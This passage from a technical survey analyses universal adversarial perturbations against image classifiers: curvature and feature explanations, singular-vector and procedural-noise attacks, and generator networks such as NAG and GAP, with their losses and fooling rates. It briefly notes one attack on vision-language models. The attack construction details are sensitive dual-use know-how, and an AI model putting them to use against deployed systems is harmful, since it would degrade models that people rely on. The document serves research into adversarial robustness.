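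The boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat facets, so strictly it has no curvature. Jetley and colleagues explain that the software compares gradients at two nearby points, which amounts to replacing the faceted boundary with a smooth one, so a crease between two facets registers as curvature.

One of the directions for "frog", in a CIFAR-10 network called Network-in-Network, looks like a mild diamond-shaped striping. Adding it to a photograph of a deer makes the network answer "frog". So does subtracting it. Jetley and colleagues plotted the frog score of many test images as they moved along this direction and found curves of nearly the same shape, shifted up or down from one image to the next. They summarise this by splitting the score for class $c$ into two parts,

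$$F_c(x) \approx G(x_d) + H(x_\perp),$$

where $x_d$ is the component of the image along the direction and $x_\perp$ is everything else. The pattern adds about the same amount to the frog score whatever the picture shows. That is a very direct explanation of why one pattern can work on many images. It also explains an oddity of the 2016 experiments, where a perturbation often had a dominant label, one that the network gave to a large share of perturbed images regardless of their content.

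The symmetry between adding and subtracting is less obvious. Jetley and colleagues suggest that contrast may be the cause. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so a useful detector has to ignore whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. Networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with fixed contrast, may not show the symmetry.

The theorem considers only boundaries that bend towards the image. Jetley and colleagues point out that the effect also occurs with negative curvature, because the sign depends on which side of the boundary an image lies. Large steps along directions of negative curvature for "frog" push frogs out of their class. Positive curvature is still more useful to an attacker, because a positively curved direction pulls images of all the other classes, nine tenths of CIFAR-10, into "frog", whereas a negatively curved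 one may affect only frogs.

Their main test compares vulnerability with accuracy. They kept only the part of each image that lies in a chosen subspace and had the network classify it. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions was enough to determine the network's decisions. The flattest directions contributed far less, and whether the curvature was positive or negative made essentially no difference. They then took perturbations made by DeepFool, by a single gradient step and by the universal algorithm, and measured how much of their length fell in the same subspaces. The subspaces that preserved accuracy also contained most of the perturbations' length, so these networks are vulnerable largely along the directions they use to classify.

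Jetley and colleagues also ran a variant of the experiment without curvature. They stacked DeepFool perturbations into a matrix and took its main directions, which requires only first derivatives, and the accuracy curves were much the same. The 2017 result, in which the subspace of normals did worse, need not contradict this, because a subspace can contain the directions a network relies on even if a random mixture of them, with a fixed sign and a limited length, fools few images.

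They also tried removing some of the vulnerable directions from the inputs to AlexNet, an ImageNet network that takes images 227 pixels wide. Shrinking the images to 100 pixels and enlarging them again removes fine detail, including part of each perturbation. DeepFool perturbations made for the original network changed the label of every image without resizing, but only 41.65% of the labels with it. Resizing also lowered accuracy from 57.75% to 48.1%. Perturbations ten times as large changed 88.3% of the labels despite the resizing, and were still only about 1.5% as long as the images. These perturbations were specific to each image, so the numbers don't carry over directly to universal ones.

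Jetley and colleagues conclude from this that suppressing a network's response to the vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy. Their evidence supports this for a network that has already been trained, but it is weaker for networks trained in some other way. Li and colleagues' proof about feature averaging gives a case where a robust and accurate network exists for the same data, but ordinary training fails to find it.

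### Perturbations that look like their target class

The diamond stripes do not look like a frog, but other perturbations resemble the class they produce. When Hayes and Danezis trained their generator to make a network classify images as "golf ball", the resulting pattern had a golf-ball texture. The bird-like shape that Poursaeed and colleagues obtained under the ℓ2 limit is another example. Such perturbations may work because they contain a faint picture of something the network recognises.

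Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tried to measure how much the image and the perturbation each influence a model's output. They ran the image, the perturbation and the sum of the two through VGG-19 separately, getting 1,000 class scores for each. They then computed the correlation between the scores for the sum and the scores for the image, and did the same for the perturbation, assuming that the one with the higher correlation has more influence.

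They first checked the assumption on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. For 445 of the pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and the higher correlation identified the right one 96% of the time. The other 555 sums received some third label, so the check leaves out more than half of the pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then added a universal perturbation with the target "sea lion" to a photograph. The scores for the sum were almost uncorrelated with those for the photograph and correlated more strongly with those for the perturbation. Gaussian noise that typically changed each pixel value by about 25 left scores that still had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the clean photograph, even though the perturbation could change each value by at most 10. They conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, and that the image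 acts like noise added to those features. By contrast, when a perturbation was made for a single image, its scores in isolation had little relation to the scores for the sum, even when the attack succeeded.

The main comparison uses one photograph and one target class, with other cases in a supplement. The perturbation dominates partly because it was optimised to make the model predict "sea lion" on as many images as possible. An untargeted perturbation, which didn't have to produce any particular label, still outweighed the photograph, but by less.

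Zhang and colleagues' second experiment is a better test of the claim that images act like noise. If the claim is true, the choice of images used to compute a perturbation should have little effect on the results. They computed targeted perturbations for ImageNet networks from photographs in three other collections, one of which (Places365) consists of scenes, and averaged the results over eight target classes. On GoogLeNet, perturbations computed from ImageNet pictures caused 59.9% of test images to be classified as the target class. With the other three collections, the figure was between 58.9% and 60.0%.

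Plain white images and random noise gave worse results as backgrounds, though, so the background has to be some kind of natural photograph. The features are also at least partly specific to the model. Zhang and colleagues could see sea-lion-like patterns in the perturbations for several networks. A real picture of a sea lion would have made other types of network predict "sea lion", but a pattern made for one type almost never did.

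### The most sensitive directions of hidden layers

The early layers of an image network respond to simple structures such as edges. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) looked for the pattern that most changes the output of one chosen layer, without using the labels or the decision boundary.

Let $f_i(x)$ be the output of layer $i$. For a small perturbation $v$, the change in this output is approximately $J_i(x)v$, where the Jacobian $J_i(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixel values. Khrulkov and Oseledets maximise the total change over a batch of images $x_j$:

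$$\max_{v}\;\sum_j \|J_i(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v\|_p = L .$$

The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. The experiments use $p=\infty$ and $L=10$, the usual pixel limit, and $q=10$, which gives most weight to the outputs that change most. The stacked matrix would take roughly 30 terabytes to store, but the power method avoids storing it. The method starts with some vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result, and repeats until the vector converges.

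With 64 images, this produced patterns that fooled VGG-19 on 60% of 50,000 validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. With 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. The patterns fooled the networks most often when the chosen layer was close to the input. They contained many edge-like lines, and Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that several closely resemble published pictures of what activates an edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet. They suggest informally that the perturbations ruin the network's processing of the image at the level of edges.

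Disturbing a layer more does not always fool the network more often. In VGG-19, the most successful pattern had a singular value of 785, while a pattern from a later layer had a value of 3,064 but a fooling rate of only 52%. Singular values from different layers are hard to compare because the layers' outputs differ in scale. Still, the method does not show what happens between the disturbed layer and the final label. In the few examples shown, perturbed images received many different labels, often with low confidence. VGG-19 labeled mashed potato as a flatworm with 26.5% confidence and a coffee mug as a candle with 40.3%. The perturbation seems to remove evidence for the original class rather than add a picture of another class.

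Each choice of layer and $q$ gives one pattern and its negative, so the method produces relatively few members of the family. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method to patterns that change only a limited number of pixel values.

This calculation is closely related to the subspace of boundary normals. With $p=q=2$, the best $v$ is the top eigenvector of $\sum_j J_i(x_j)^T J_i(x_j)$. Replacing the layer's output with a single number, such as the training loss, turns each Jacobian into a gradient $g_j$ and the matrix into $\sum_j g_j g_j^T$. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions that the gradients at many inputs have in common.

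Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, use this matrix outside image classification. A channel decoder receives a block of transmitted bits mixed with noise and has to recover the bits. Lei and colleagues smooth the decoder's loss by averaging it over small random shifts, which guarantees that the slope changes at a limited rate $\beta$. A shift of size $\alpha$ along a unit direction $v$ then raises the loss on signal $j$ by at least

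$$\alpha\, v^T g_j - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\alpha^2 .$$

The best size is $\alpha = v^T g_j/\beta$, which yields $(v^T g_j)^2/(2\beta)$. The $v$ that maximizes the average of this quantity over signals is exactly the top eigenvector. Because the derivation lets the size and sign of $\alpha$ vary from signal to signal, it justifies a universal direction but not a fixed perturbation, as does the flat theorem.

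The resulting eigenvector still worked well in experiments. On one short code at the lowest noise level, the neural decoder CrossMPT failed on one block in 50,000. Adding the eigenvector, at a stated length of a thousandth of the signal's, raised the failure rate to one block in 340. A vector found by direct optimisation raised it to one in 640. Across all 24 combinations of decoder, code and noise level, the eigenvector did more damage than the optimised vector, which did more than random noise of equal length.

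The ranking is easier to believe than the absolute numbers. Random noise of the stated length raised the failure rate to one in 9,800, about five times the clean rate, although it would add only about 0.0005% to the noise power already in the channel. Either the decoder is extremely sensitive to added noise or the perturbations were larger than stated. The ranking shows that shared gradient directions exist in systems that have nothing to do with edges or textures. Lei and colleagues use only the top eigenvector, so their results don't show how many such directions there are.

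### Procedural noise

If edge-like patterns disturb early layers, an attacker might be able to draw such patterns without access to any network. Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, did this with procedural noise, a group of simple formulas that graphics programmers use to generate textures such as marble or wood. Gabor noise, for example, scatters many copies of a small striped patch over the image:

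$$g(x,y)=e^{-\pi\sigma^2(x^2+y^2)}\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\omega+y\sin\omega)\Big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the spacing of the stripes, $\omega$ is their angle, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the patch fades out from its centre. A fourth parameter sets the number of stripe angles. Perlin noise, the other type, starts from a smooth random texture and passes it through a sine function to create bands. It also has four parameters. Each formula therefore defines a distribution of patterns that anyone can sample without any training.

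Co and colleagues drew 1,000 patterns of each type, with pixel changes limited to 16, and added them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. On Inception v3, the median error rate was 57.7% for Perlin patterns and 27.0% for random patterns. Inception v3 mislabels 22.3% of clean images, so the median Perlin pattern changed at least 35% of the labels, and possibly many more.

A follow-up study measured the fooling rate directly. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, used 1,000 random Gabor patterns at a limit of 12 on three networks. They measured how many images each pattern fools, and also how many patterns fool each image:

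| Network | Median fooling rate, random noise | Median fooling rate, Gabor | Fooling rate, middle half of Gabor patterns | Share of Gabor patterns that fool an image, middle half of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 21.0% | 55.5% | 49.3–61.5% | 18.4–90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 46.8% | 44.3–50.1% | 7.0–84.6% |
| Inception v3 | 13.2% | 34.9% | 32.8–36.9% | 0.3–65.6% |

A typical pattern fools most images only on VGG-19, so few of the patterns count as universal under the strict definition on the other two networks. The angle of the stripes made little difference to the fooling rate within the tested range. Stripes at clearly different angles are nearly perpendicular as vectors, so the successful patterns spread over many directions.

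The last two columns bear on the curvature theorem. In its proof, the average fooling rate is high because most directions fool *each* image. With Gabor noise, by contrast, the patterns are all about equally effective, but the images differ widely in how many patterns fool them. On Inception v3, a quarter of the images changed label under at most three of the 1,000 patterns, while another quarter changed under more than 650. Gabor patterns are not drawn from the curved subspace, so the table doesn't refute the theorem, but it does show that a thousand different patterns can have high fooling rates mainly because they fool many of the same images.

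The 2018 study provides similar evidence. Images vulnerable to Gabor noise were usually also vulnerable to Perlin noise, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.92. Images that the network mislabels even without added noise probably inflate these correlations, since they tend to count as successes for both types of noise.

The labels given to the perturbed images mostly lack the class preference that Jetley and colleagues describe. For about 90% of the Gabor patterns in the 2018 study, the most common wrong label covered no more than 9% of the images. In the exceptions, the labels seem to describe what the patterns look like. For one pattern, 37.8% of the fooled images were labeled "window screen", and Perlin noise often produced "brain coral", "maze" or "shower curtain". But for a Gabor pattern with nearly the same error rate, the top label, "quilt", covered only 6.0% of the fooled images.

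Co and colleagues infer that the noise exploits simple features that many classes share, such as stripes and edges. Their evidence is that their patterns look like the early-layer patterns of Khrulkov and Oseledets and like the filters that convolutional networks learn in their first layers. The inference is plausible, but they did not record what the noise does to the hidden layers, which the 2019 paper lists as future work. The attack works whether or not this explanation is correct. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) adds two more noise formulas, Simplex and Worley.

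### Boundary shape and features

Zhang and colleagues argue that perturbations contain features. They contrast this with the view of Jetley and colleagues, which, as they read it, is that perturbations exploit curved directions and thereby behave like features. The two sets of measurements do not conflict. If a pattern adds a large, nearly fixed amount to each class score whatever the image shows, the scores for the image plus the pattern will follow the scores for the pattern alone, as Zhang and colleagues observed. A strong response to a feature also bends the boundary along the feature's direction if the response grows faster than linearly, as it does for the frog stripes. The two groups disagree mostly about which description to start from, and Zhang and colleagues are right that one can compute good perturbations without referring to the boundary.

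The accounts differ in what they predict about labels. The curvature theorem guarantees that the label changes but doesn't specify the new label. Perturbations that carry features of a particular class should each have a dominant label, while those that carry stripes and edges common to many classes should produce scattered wrong labels. The targeted perturbations fit the class-feature account and most procedural noise fits the stripes-and-edges account, so universal perturbations probably include both kinds. The proportion of each is unknown because every study here made its perturbations by its own method, and the method can determine which kind is found, as when a study draws stripes or optimises for "sea lion". The slices along perturbations from the iterative algorithm are the best evidence free of this problem, since nothing in that algorithm favours curved directions.

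Subtracting a perturbation instead of adding it would help to distinguish the accounts. Under the curvature theorem, both $v$ and $-v$ lead out of the image's region. A plain class feature that raises the "sea lion" score when added should lower it when subtracted, unless the network ignores contrast, as Jetley and colleagues suggest. Their frog direction passes this test, but it came from a curvature calculation. A perturbation optimised without reference to curvature would be more informative, but Zhang and colleagues do not report what happens when they subtract theirs.

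## How generator networks learn to produce universal perturbations

A generator network learns a distribution of perturbations only from the target model's errors, whereas with procedural noise or the curved subspace of LeNet, a researcher specifies the distribution in advance. Three such generator designs appeared in December 2017. Hayes and Danezis report that the preprint by Poursaeed and colleagues came out 12 hours before theirs, and the one by Mopuri and colleagues three days after theirs.

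### The training loop

The three designs share one loop. A training step runs as follows.

1. Take a random input $z$.
2. The generator $G$ turns $z$ into a raw pattern the size of an image.
3. Shrink or cap the pattern so that it meets the perturbation budget. The result is $\delta$.
4. Add $\delta$ to a training image $x$.
5. Run $x+\delta$ through the target model, which outputs a probability for every label.
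6. Compute a loss that is low when the model has abandoned the image's original label, and adjust the generator's weights to lower it. The target model's weights stay frozen.

The adjustment in step 6 uses the chain rule. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor describes how the loss responds to each pixel value. Computing it means passing the error backwards through the target model, so training requires white-box access. Directly optimising a single pattern uses only this factor. The second factor converts the desired change in pixels into a change in the generator's weights.

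The generator receives $z$ but never the image, so it cannot tailor its output to that image. It can lower the average loss only by finding patterns that work on many images. After training, the attacker can make new patterns without the target model.

### Differences from an ordinary generative adversarial network

The loop resembles a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. In a GAN for photographs, the generator turns random vectors into pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. The generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real, using its feedback to imitate the distribution of real photographs.

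Mopuri and colleagues had no collection of universal perturbations to use as training data, the way a GAN uses photographs. They write that they know "only a single attribute" of the perturbations they want, which is that they fool the target model. They therefore replace the discriminator with the frozen target model, and the usual GAN loss with one that measures fooling. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminative loss to their fooling loss but got worse results.

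Dropping the discriminator makes training easier, because only one network changes and it minimises a single loss, but it also removes a safeguard against repetitive output. If a GAN's generator keeps producing the same convincing picture, the discriminator can learn to reject it, and the generator then has to produce something else. A frozen classifier doesn't change, so a pattern that fools it at one point in training will fool it for the rest of training.

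### Three designs

The designs differ in their inputs, how they enforce the budget, and their losses. In the table, $q$ is the probability that the target model assigns to the original label after the perturbation.

| | Hayes and Danezis | Poursaeed and colleagues | Mopuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 numbers from a normal distribution | An image-sized pattern of uniform random values | 10 uniform random numbers between −1 and 1 |
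| Size control | Scale factor that grows during training | Whole pattern shrunk to fit the budget | Each value capped separately |
| Original label | Model's label for the clean image | Correct label | Model's label for the clean image |
| Fooling loss | Gap between log-probabilities | $-\log(-\log q)$ | $-\log(1-q)$ |
| Other terms | Penalty on size | None | Diversity term |

The universal adversarial network of Hayes and Danezis passes the latent vector through five deconvolution layers, which expand it into a 33 by 33 grid, and then through three fully connected layers. For ImageNet, the last layer has about 154 million weights because it connects 1,024 units to 150,528 pixel values. No nonlinearity follows it, so each raw output is a fixed pattern plus a weighted sum of 1,024 others. The generator therefore resembles the method that mixes special directions at random, but training chooses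 both the directions and the rule for mixing them.

Let $c_0$ be the label of the clean image and $p_i$ the probability of label $i$ for the perturbed image. The loss is

$$\max\Big\{\log p_{c_0}-\max_{i\neq c_0}\log p_i,\;-\kappa\Big\}+\alpha\,\|\delta\|_p .$$

If the original label has probability 0.6 and its closest rival 0.3, the first part equals $\log 2$, or 0.69, and it falls to zero when the two probabilities are equal. Hayes and Danezis set the confidence threshold $\kappa$ to 0 in all experiments, so an image stops contributing to this part once its label changes. They use logarithms because most target models give one label nearly all the probability. A classifier turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by a common total, which cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from the other. The first part is therefore the score gap that the iterative algorithm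 closes in its step 2, with the sign reversed.

A factor $\omega$ multiplies the raw pattern to control its size. Hayes and Danezis start $\omega$ at about a tenth of the largest value that the budget allows and raise it whenever the loss stops falling. They also penalise the size of the scaled pattern, with weight $\alpha=4$. As written, this penalty fits poorly with the suggested starting value, $\omega=\epsilon/(10\|\delta_0\|_p)$, where $\delta_0$ is the raw pattern. If the program recomputed this value for every output, every scaled pattern would have size $\epsilon/10$, so the penalty would be constant and have no effect on training.

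The penalty has an effect only if $\omega$ is a constant that does not depend on the output. The example command in *Code for Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* suggests that it is, since it sets a shrink factor of 0.00075 with steps of 0.0001. The same command sets the weight on the ℓ2 penalty to 0.00001 instead of 4. The units may differ, but the formula alone is not enough to conclude that the penalty had a large effect.

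"Generative Adversarial Perturbations", by Poursaeed and colleagues, uses two existing image-to-image networks. The U-Net compresses its input and expands it again, with shortcuts between layers of equal size. The ResNet generator sends a compressed version of the input through residual blocks. The ResNet generator did better in most experiments, though the published ℓ2 results come from the U-Net.

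Their loss starts from cross-entropy, $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. Cross-entropy is large when $q$ is small, which is what an attacker wants, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the cross-entropy. An alternative loss, which steers each image towards the model's least likely label, did about equally well. Their best result on the Inception network came from a loss on raw scores, taken from the same line of work that Hayes and Danezis adapted.

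This design probably does not learn a family of perturbations. Poursaeed and colleagues set out to learn a function that turns any random pattern into a universal perturbation, and they write that changing the input would give a diverse set. But when they describe training, they feed the network a single fixed random pattern, $z_0$. They use similar words in their conference slides, where a randomly sampled pattern becomes "the universal perturbation". With a fixed input, the loss depends only on $G(z_0)$, and training never tests the network on another input.

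A second random pattern might therefore produce a useless perturbation, or it might produce nearly the same one, because two fields of independent random values have very similar local statistics and a convolutional network can easily learn to ignore the differences. The paper reports no test of a second input. Retraining with a new fixed pattern could give a new perturbation, but each one would require a full training run. As published, the design computes one perturbation by adjusting a network's weights instead of adjusting the pixel values directly.

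**NAG.** Mopuri and colleagues expand ten random numbers into 7,168 values with a fully connected layer, then into a full image with a series of deconvolution layers. (There are five of these layers according to the main text and seven according to the appendix.) The last step applies the function $10\tanh$, which keeps every pixel value between −10 and 10. Poursaeed and colleagues instead scale down the whole pattern, so one large value can weaken the rest. If one raw value is 20 and the others are near 5, scaling leaves the others near 2.5, a quarter of the limit, unless the network learns to even out the raw values.

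Mopuri and colleagues also tried latent vectors of 50 and 100 numbers. Fooling rates hardly changed, but the patterns from ten numbers looked more varied to them. This is odd, because a network with 100 inputs can do everything a network with ten can by giving the other 90 zero weight. If their visual impression is right, training limits the variety, rather than the length of the latent vector.

### What the fooling losses emphasise

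All three groups avoid the simplest loss, the negative of cross-entropy, $\log q$. The reason lies in how hard each loss pushes on a given image. This push is the rate at which the loss falls as the log-odds of the original label, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, decrease. For a loss $L(q)$, it equals $q(1-q)\,L'(q)$.

| Probability of original label ($q$) | Plain negative cross-entropy | Hayes and Danezis (two labels only) | Poursaeed and colleagues | Mopuri and colleagues |
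|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Plain cross-entropy gets nearly all of its gradient from images that the perturbation already fools. The other losses concentrate on images that it does not yet fool, which is what training a universal perturbation requires. They differ mainly in their gradients after an image's label has changed. The margin loss's gradient drops to zero at once, that of NAG's loss shrinks gradually, and that of Poursaeed and colleagues' loss stays moderate.

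The designs also differ in which label they push the model's predictions away from. Poursaeed and colleagues use the correct label, so their loss tracks the error rate under attack. An image that the model already misclassifies has a low loss, whether or not the perturbation changes its label. The other two designs use the label that the model gives to the clean image, so their losses correspond to the fooling rate.

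### The diversity term

NAG adds a second term to reward variety. Each training step uses a batch of 32 or 64 images and as many perturbations. The program adds perturbation $\delta_n$ to image $x_n$, then shuffles the perturbations so that none keeps its place, and adds them to the same images again. Every image now exists in two perturbed versions. The diversity term compares the model's outputs for the two versions:

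$$L_d=-\sum_{n} d\big(f(x_n+\delta_n),\,f(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big).$$

Here $f$ is the vector of label probabilities and $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Both versions start from the same photograph, so any difference between the outputs is due to the perturbations. The full loss is $L_f+\lambda L_d$, where $L_f$ is the fooling loss, and Mopuri and colleagues set $\lambda=1$.

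Suppose a model with three labels gives a clean image the first label, and two paired perturbations each reduce the probability of this label to 0.1. The fooling loss for each is $-\log(1-0.1)=0.105$. If one perturbation leads to the output $(0.1,\,0.8,\,0.1)$ and the other to $(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.8)$, the dot product of the outputs is $0.01+0.08+0.08=0.17$, and each has a squared length of 0.66. Their cosine similarity is $0.17/0.66=0.26$, so the distance between them is $1-0.26=0.74$. If both perturbations lead to the same output, the distance is 0.

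| Effect of the two perturbations | Average fooling loss | Cosine distance | Total with $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both produce the same wrong label | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| They produce different wrong labels | 0.105 | 0.742 | −0.637 |
| One fools the model, the other leaves $(0.8,\,0.1,\,0.1)$ | 0.857 | 0.742 | 0.115 |

The term rewards differences in the model's output, and pixel values affect it only through that output. Two patterns at right angles get no reward if they lead to the same probabilities, a case the curvature theorem leaves open. Two nearly identical patterns can get the full 0.742 if the perturbed image lies close to the boundary between two wrong labels.

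The diversity term can also reward a perturbation that fails. In the last row of the table, one of the perturbations does not change the label, yet the total is almost as low as when both produce the same wrong label. With $\lambda=10$, the total for that row drops to −6.6, far below the 0.105 for two perturbations that produce the same wrong label. Different wrong labels would still give a lower total, but where a generator cannot find them, a heavily weighted diversity term makes the total lower for a weaker perturbation than for a repeated one. Mopuri and colleagues' own measurements show the fooling rate falling as $\lambda$ grows, although Weng and colleagues describe the term as a way to increase it.

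The diversity term can also compare hidden-layer features instead of final outputs. Mopuri and colleagues tried this on two hidden layers of VGG-F, using Euclidean distance to measure how far apart the features were, and the fooling rate changed by less than two percentage points. They kept the final probabilities because the resulting patterns looked more varied. The choice of layer determines what kind of variety the generator learns, since a hidden-layer term would reward patterns that disturb the network in different ways even if they produced the same label.

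Later work using this loss did not always give the diversity term much weight. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) uses both of NAG's terms and the ten-number input, but multiplies the diversity term by only 0.0003 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 for two sets of small greyscale images. These weights are hard to compare with $\lambda=1$ if one program sums over the batch and the other averages. But even if the CIFAR-10 program summed the diversity term over its batch of 32 and averaged the fooling loss, the effective weight would be about 0.01.

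### Why a generator can collapse to one output

GAN researchers use the term mode collapse for a generator that turns many different latent vectors into nearly the same output. For a generator of universal perturbations without a diversity term, total collapse is one of the best possible solutions. Let $\ell(\delta)$ be the average fooling loss of a pattern over all training images. The training loss is the average of $\ell$ over the generator's outputs, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value:

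$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell(G(z))\big]\;\geq\;\min_{\delta}\,\ell(\delta).$$

A generator that ignores $z$ and always outputs the best pattern reaches this minimum. A generator with varied outputs can do no better, and it matches the minimum only if every output is as good as that pattern. A network can also ignore $z$ easily, with zero weights on $z$ and a pattern built from its constant terms.

Hayes and Danezis's generator can collapse to a single output, because neither the margin loss nor the size penalty compares one output with another. They report that its outputs do differ and that varying the input reduces accuracy only slightly. Since the loss does not reward this variety, it must come from the random starting weights and the path of training. Collapse is not an issue for Poursaeed and colleagues' fixed-input design, which trains the generator to produce only one output.

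The diversity term rules out complete collapse whenever the generator can cause two different wrong labels. In the example, moving from one shared label to two reduces the loss from 0.105 to −0.637. Partial collapse remains possible because the term ignores the distance between latent vectors, so the generator gets the same reward whether two different outputs come from distant latent vectors or nearly identical ones.

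Remedies for mode collapse in ordinary GANs take the latent vectors into account. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Normalized Diversification*, train the generator to preserve relative distances, so that latent vectors far apart produce outputs far apart. *Alleviating Mode Collapse in GAN via Diversity Penalty Module* (2021) penalises the generator when different latent vectors produce outputs with similar features. Either method would also apply to perturbations, with distances measured in pixels or in the target model's features. Both would spread the outputs more evenly, but neither would guarantee that they cover the whole family of universal perturbations.

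### Why no loss term demands the whole family

Every term in these losses is an average over patterns that the generator produces, so the generator can omit most universal perturbations without increasing the loss. In a GAN for photographs, training on real pictures can at least partly correct such omissions. If the generator never produces dogs, the discriminator can learn that a picture of a dog is certainly real, and the generator can then lower its loss by producing one. The perturbation generators are trained without a comparable sample of universal perturbations that could show which ones are missing.

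The diversity term cannot fill this gap, because a few distinct effects are enough to obtain most of its reward. Suppose that a generator produced only $K$ patterns, all equally often, and that each pattern made the model assign the same label to every image with full confidence, with a different label for each pattern. Two random draws would be the same pattern with probability $1/K$, so the average cosine distance would be $1-1/K$. This is 0.5 for two patterns, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred, with an upper limit of 1. Ten patterns would therefore be enough for 90% of the available reward, even if the family contained thousands of others. Adding a hundred variations of each pattern that had the same effect as the original would not increase the reward.

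A real generator is a continuous function, so it cannot jump between ten separate patterns, but it can move quickly from one to the next. Its outputs also form one connected set. If the effective perturbations formed separate regions, the generator could reach a second region only by passing through patterns that do not work. Mopuri and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that adversarial perturbations occupy large contiguous regions. This makes it reasonable to assume that the effective perturbations are connected, but they could still extend far beyond what the generator learns to produce.

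NAG's loss rewards strong patterns with several different effects, so the claim that NAG models "the distribution" of universal perturbations does not follow from that loss.

### Combining distortion with added noise

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, built a later generator, GUAP, that also bends the image. A single random input passes through a shared encoder and then through two decoders. One decoder outputs ordinary noise $\delta$ with an ℓ∞ limit. The other outputs a flow field $F$, which gives every pixel position a small horizontal and vertical displacement. The perturbed image is

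$$x_{\text{adv}}=T_F(x)+\delta,$$

where $T_F$ moves the picture's content according to the flow field and interpolates between neighbouring pixels when a displacement is a fraction of a pixel.

GUAP is universal in that it applies the same flow field to every image, but the resulting change in pixel values depends on the image. Shifting a patch of clear sky by a tenth of a pixel changes almost nothing, whereas the same shift at the edge of a wing changes a lot. With the distortion set to zero, GUAP generates ordinary universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image. Even in that form, its reported fooling rates were higher than those of the 2017 designs.

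A number $\tau$, usually 0.1, limits the distortion. For each of the four neighbour directions, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues take the difference between a pixel's displacement and its neighbour's, and compute the root mean square over the whole image. The largest of the four results must be at most $\tau$. They infer that the limit holds for every pixel, but a limit on an average does not imply that. The formula also limits only differences between neighbours, so moving the whole image sideways by the same amount counts as zero distortion. The constraint therefore does not guarantee the statement that $\tau=0.1$ moves at most a tenth of a pixel's content.

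GUAP's fooling loss is $-\log(1-\log q)$. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues chose it because plain cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one thoroughly fooled image can dominate the average. An image with $q$ of one in a million has a cross-entropy of 13.8, but the logarithm reduces its contribution to 2.7. Measured as in the table of losses, the push is 0.01 at $q=0.99$, rises to about 0.3 near $q=0.3$, and falls to 0.18 at $q=0.01$. The loss therefore pushes hardest on images close to changing label and very little on those the model is still certain about. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, it usually did better than plain cross-entropy.

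The GUAP paper describes capturing a distribution, but GUAP has no diversity term. Its published algorithm draws a new random input at every step, applies the resulting flow field and noise to a whole batch of images, and finally returns one flow field and one noise pattern. The argument about averages implies that a generator that ignores its input would fully serve this purpose.

### Later designs

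Another early variation changes the training images rather than the generator. Chaubey and colleagues describe a method called Ask, Acquire and Attack, for attackers who have the target model but no photographs. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the model assigns a chosen label with high confidence. A generator then trains on these synthetic images instead of photographs, using a fooling loss and a diversity loss like NAG's. The method aims to produce many universal perturbations, and it has the same limits on coverage.

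More recent generators have mostly aimed at a single strong perturbation. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, attack vision-language models, which convert pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture lies close to its own caption. Their generator receives a fixed noise input together with the numbers for the current image's captions. Let $A$ measure how close the perturbed image lies to its own captions, and $B$ how close it lies to captions chosen for being far from the clean image. One part of the loss is

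$$\log\frac{A}{A+B},$$

which falls as the image moves away from its own captions and towards the wrong ones. Another part pushes the perturbed image away from the clean one. A matching generator replaces one word in the caption.

Because the captions are an input, the formula would allow a different perturbation for each image, but Fang and colleagues describe the result as one pair of perturbations, one for pictures and one for text, that works across inputs. The attack is therefore meant to be universal and does not learn a family of perturbations. They also found that Poursaeed and colleagues' generator outperformed the iterative algorithm on these models, and they credit "the excellent distributional modeling capability of generators". That explanation is hard to accept because Poursaeed and colleagues describe training the network on one fixed input. The advantage more probably comes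 from the loss or the network's structure.

In *The Power of Many*, each image gets its own perturbation, and "universal" means that the perturbations do not depend on any particular classifier. At the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data), the program gives the classifier new random weights and freezes them, so the generator cannot specialise in one target model.
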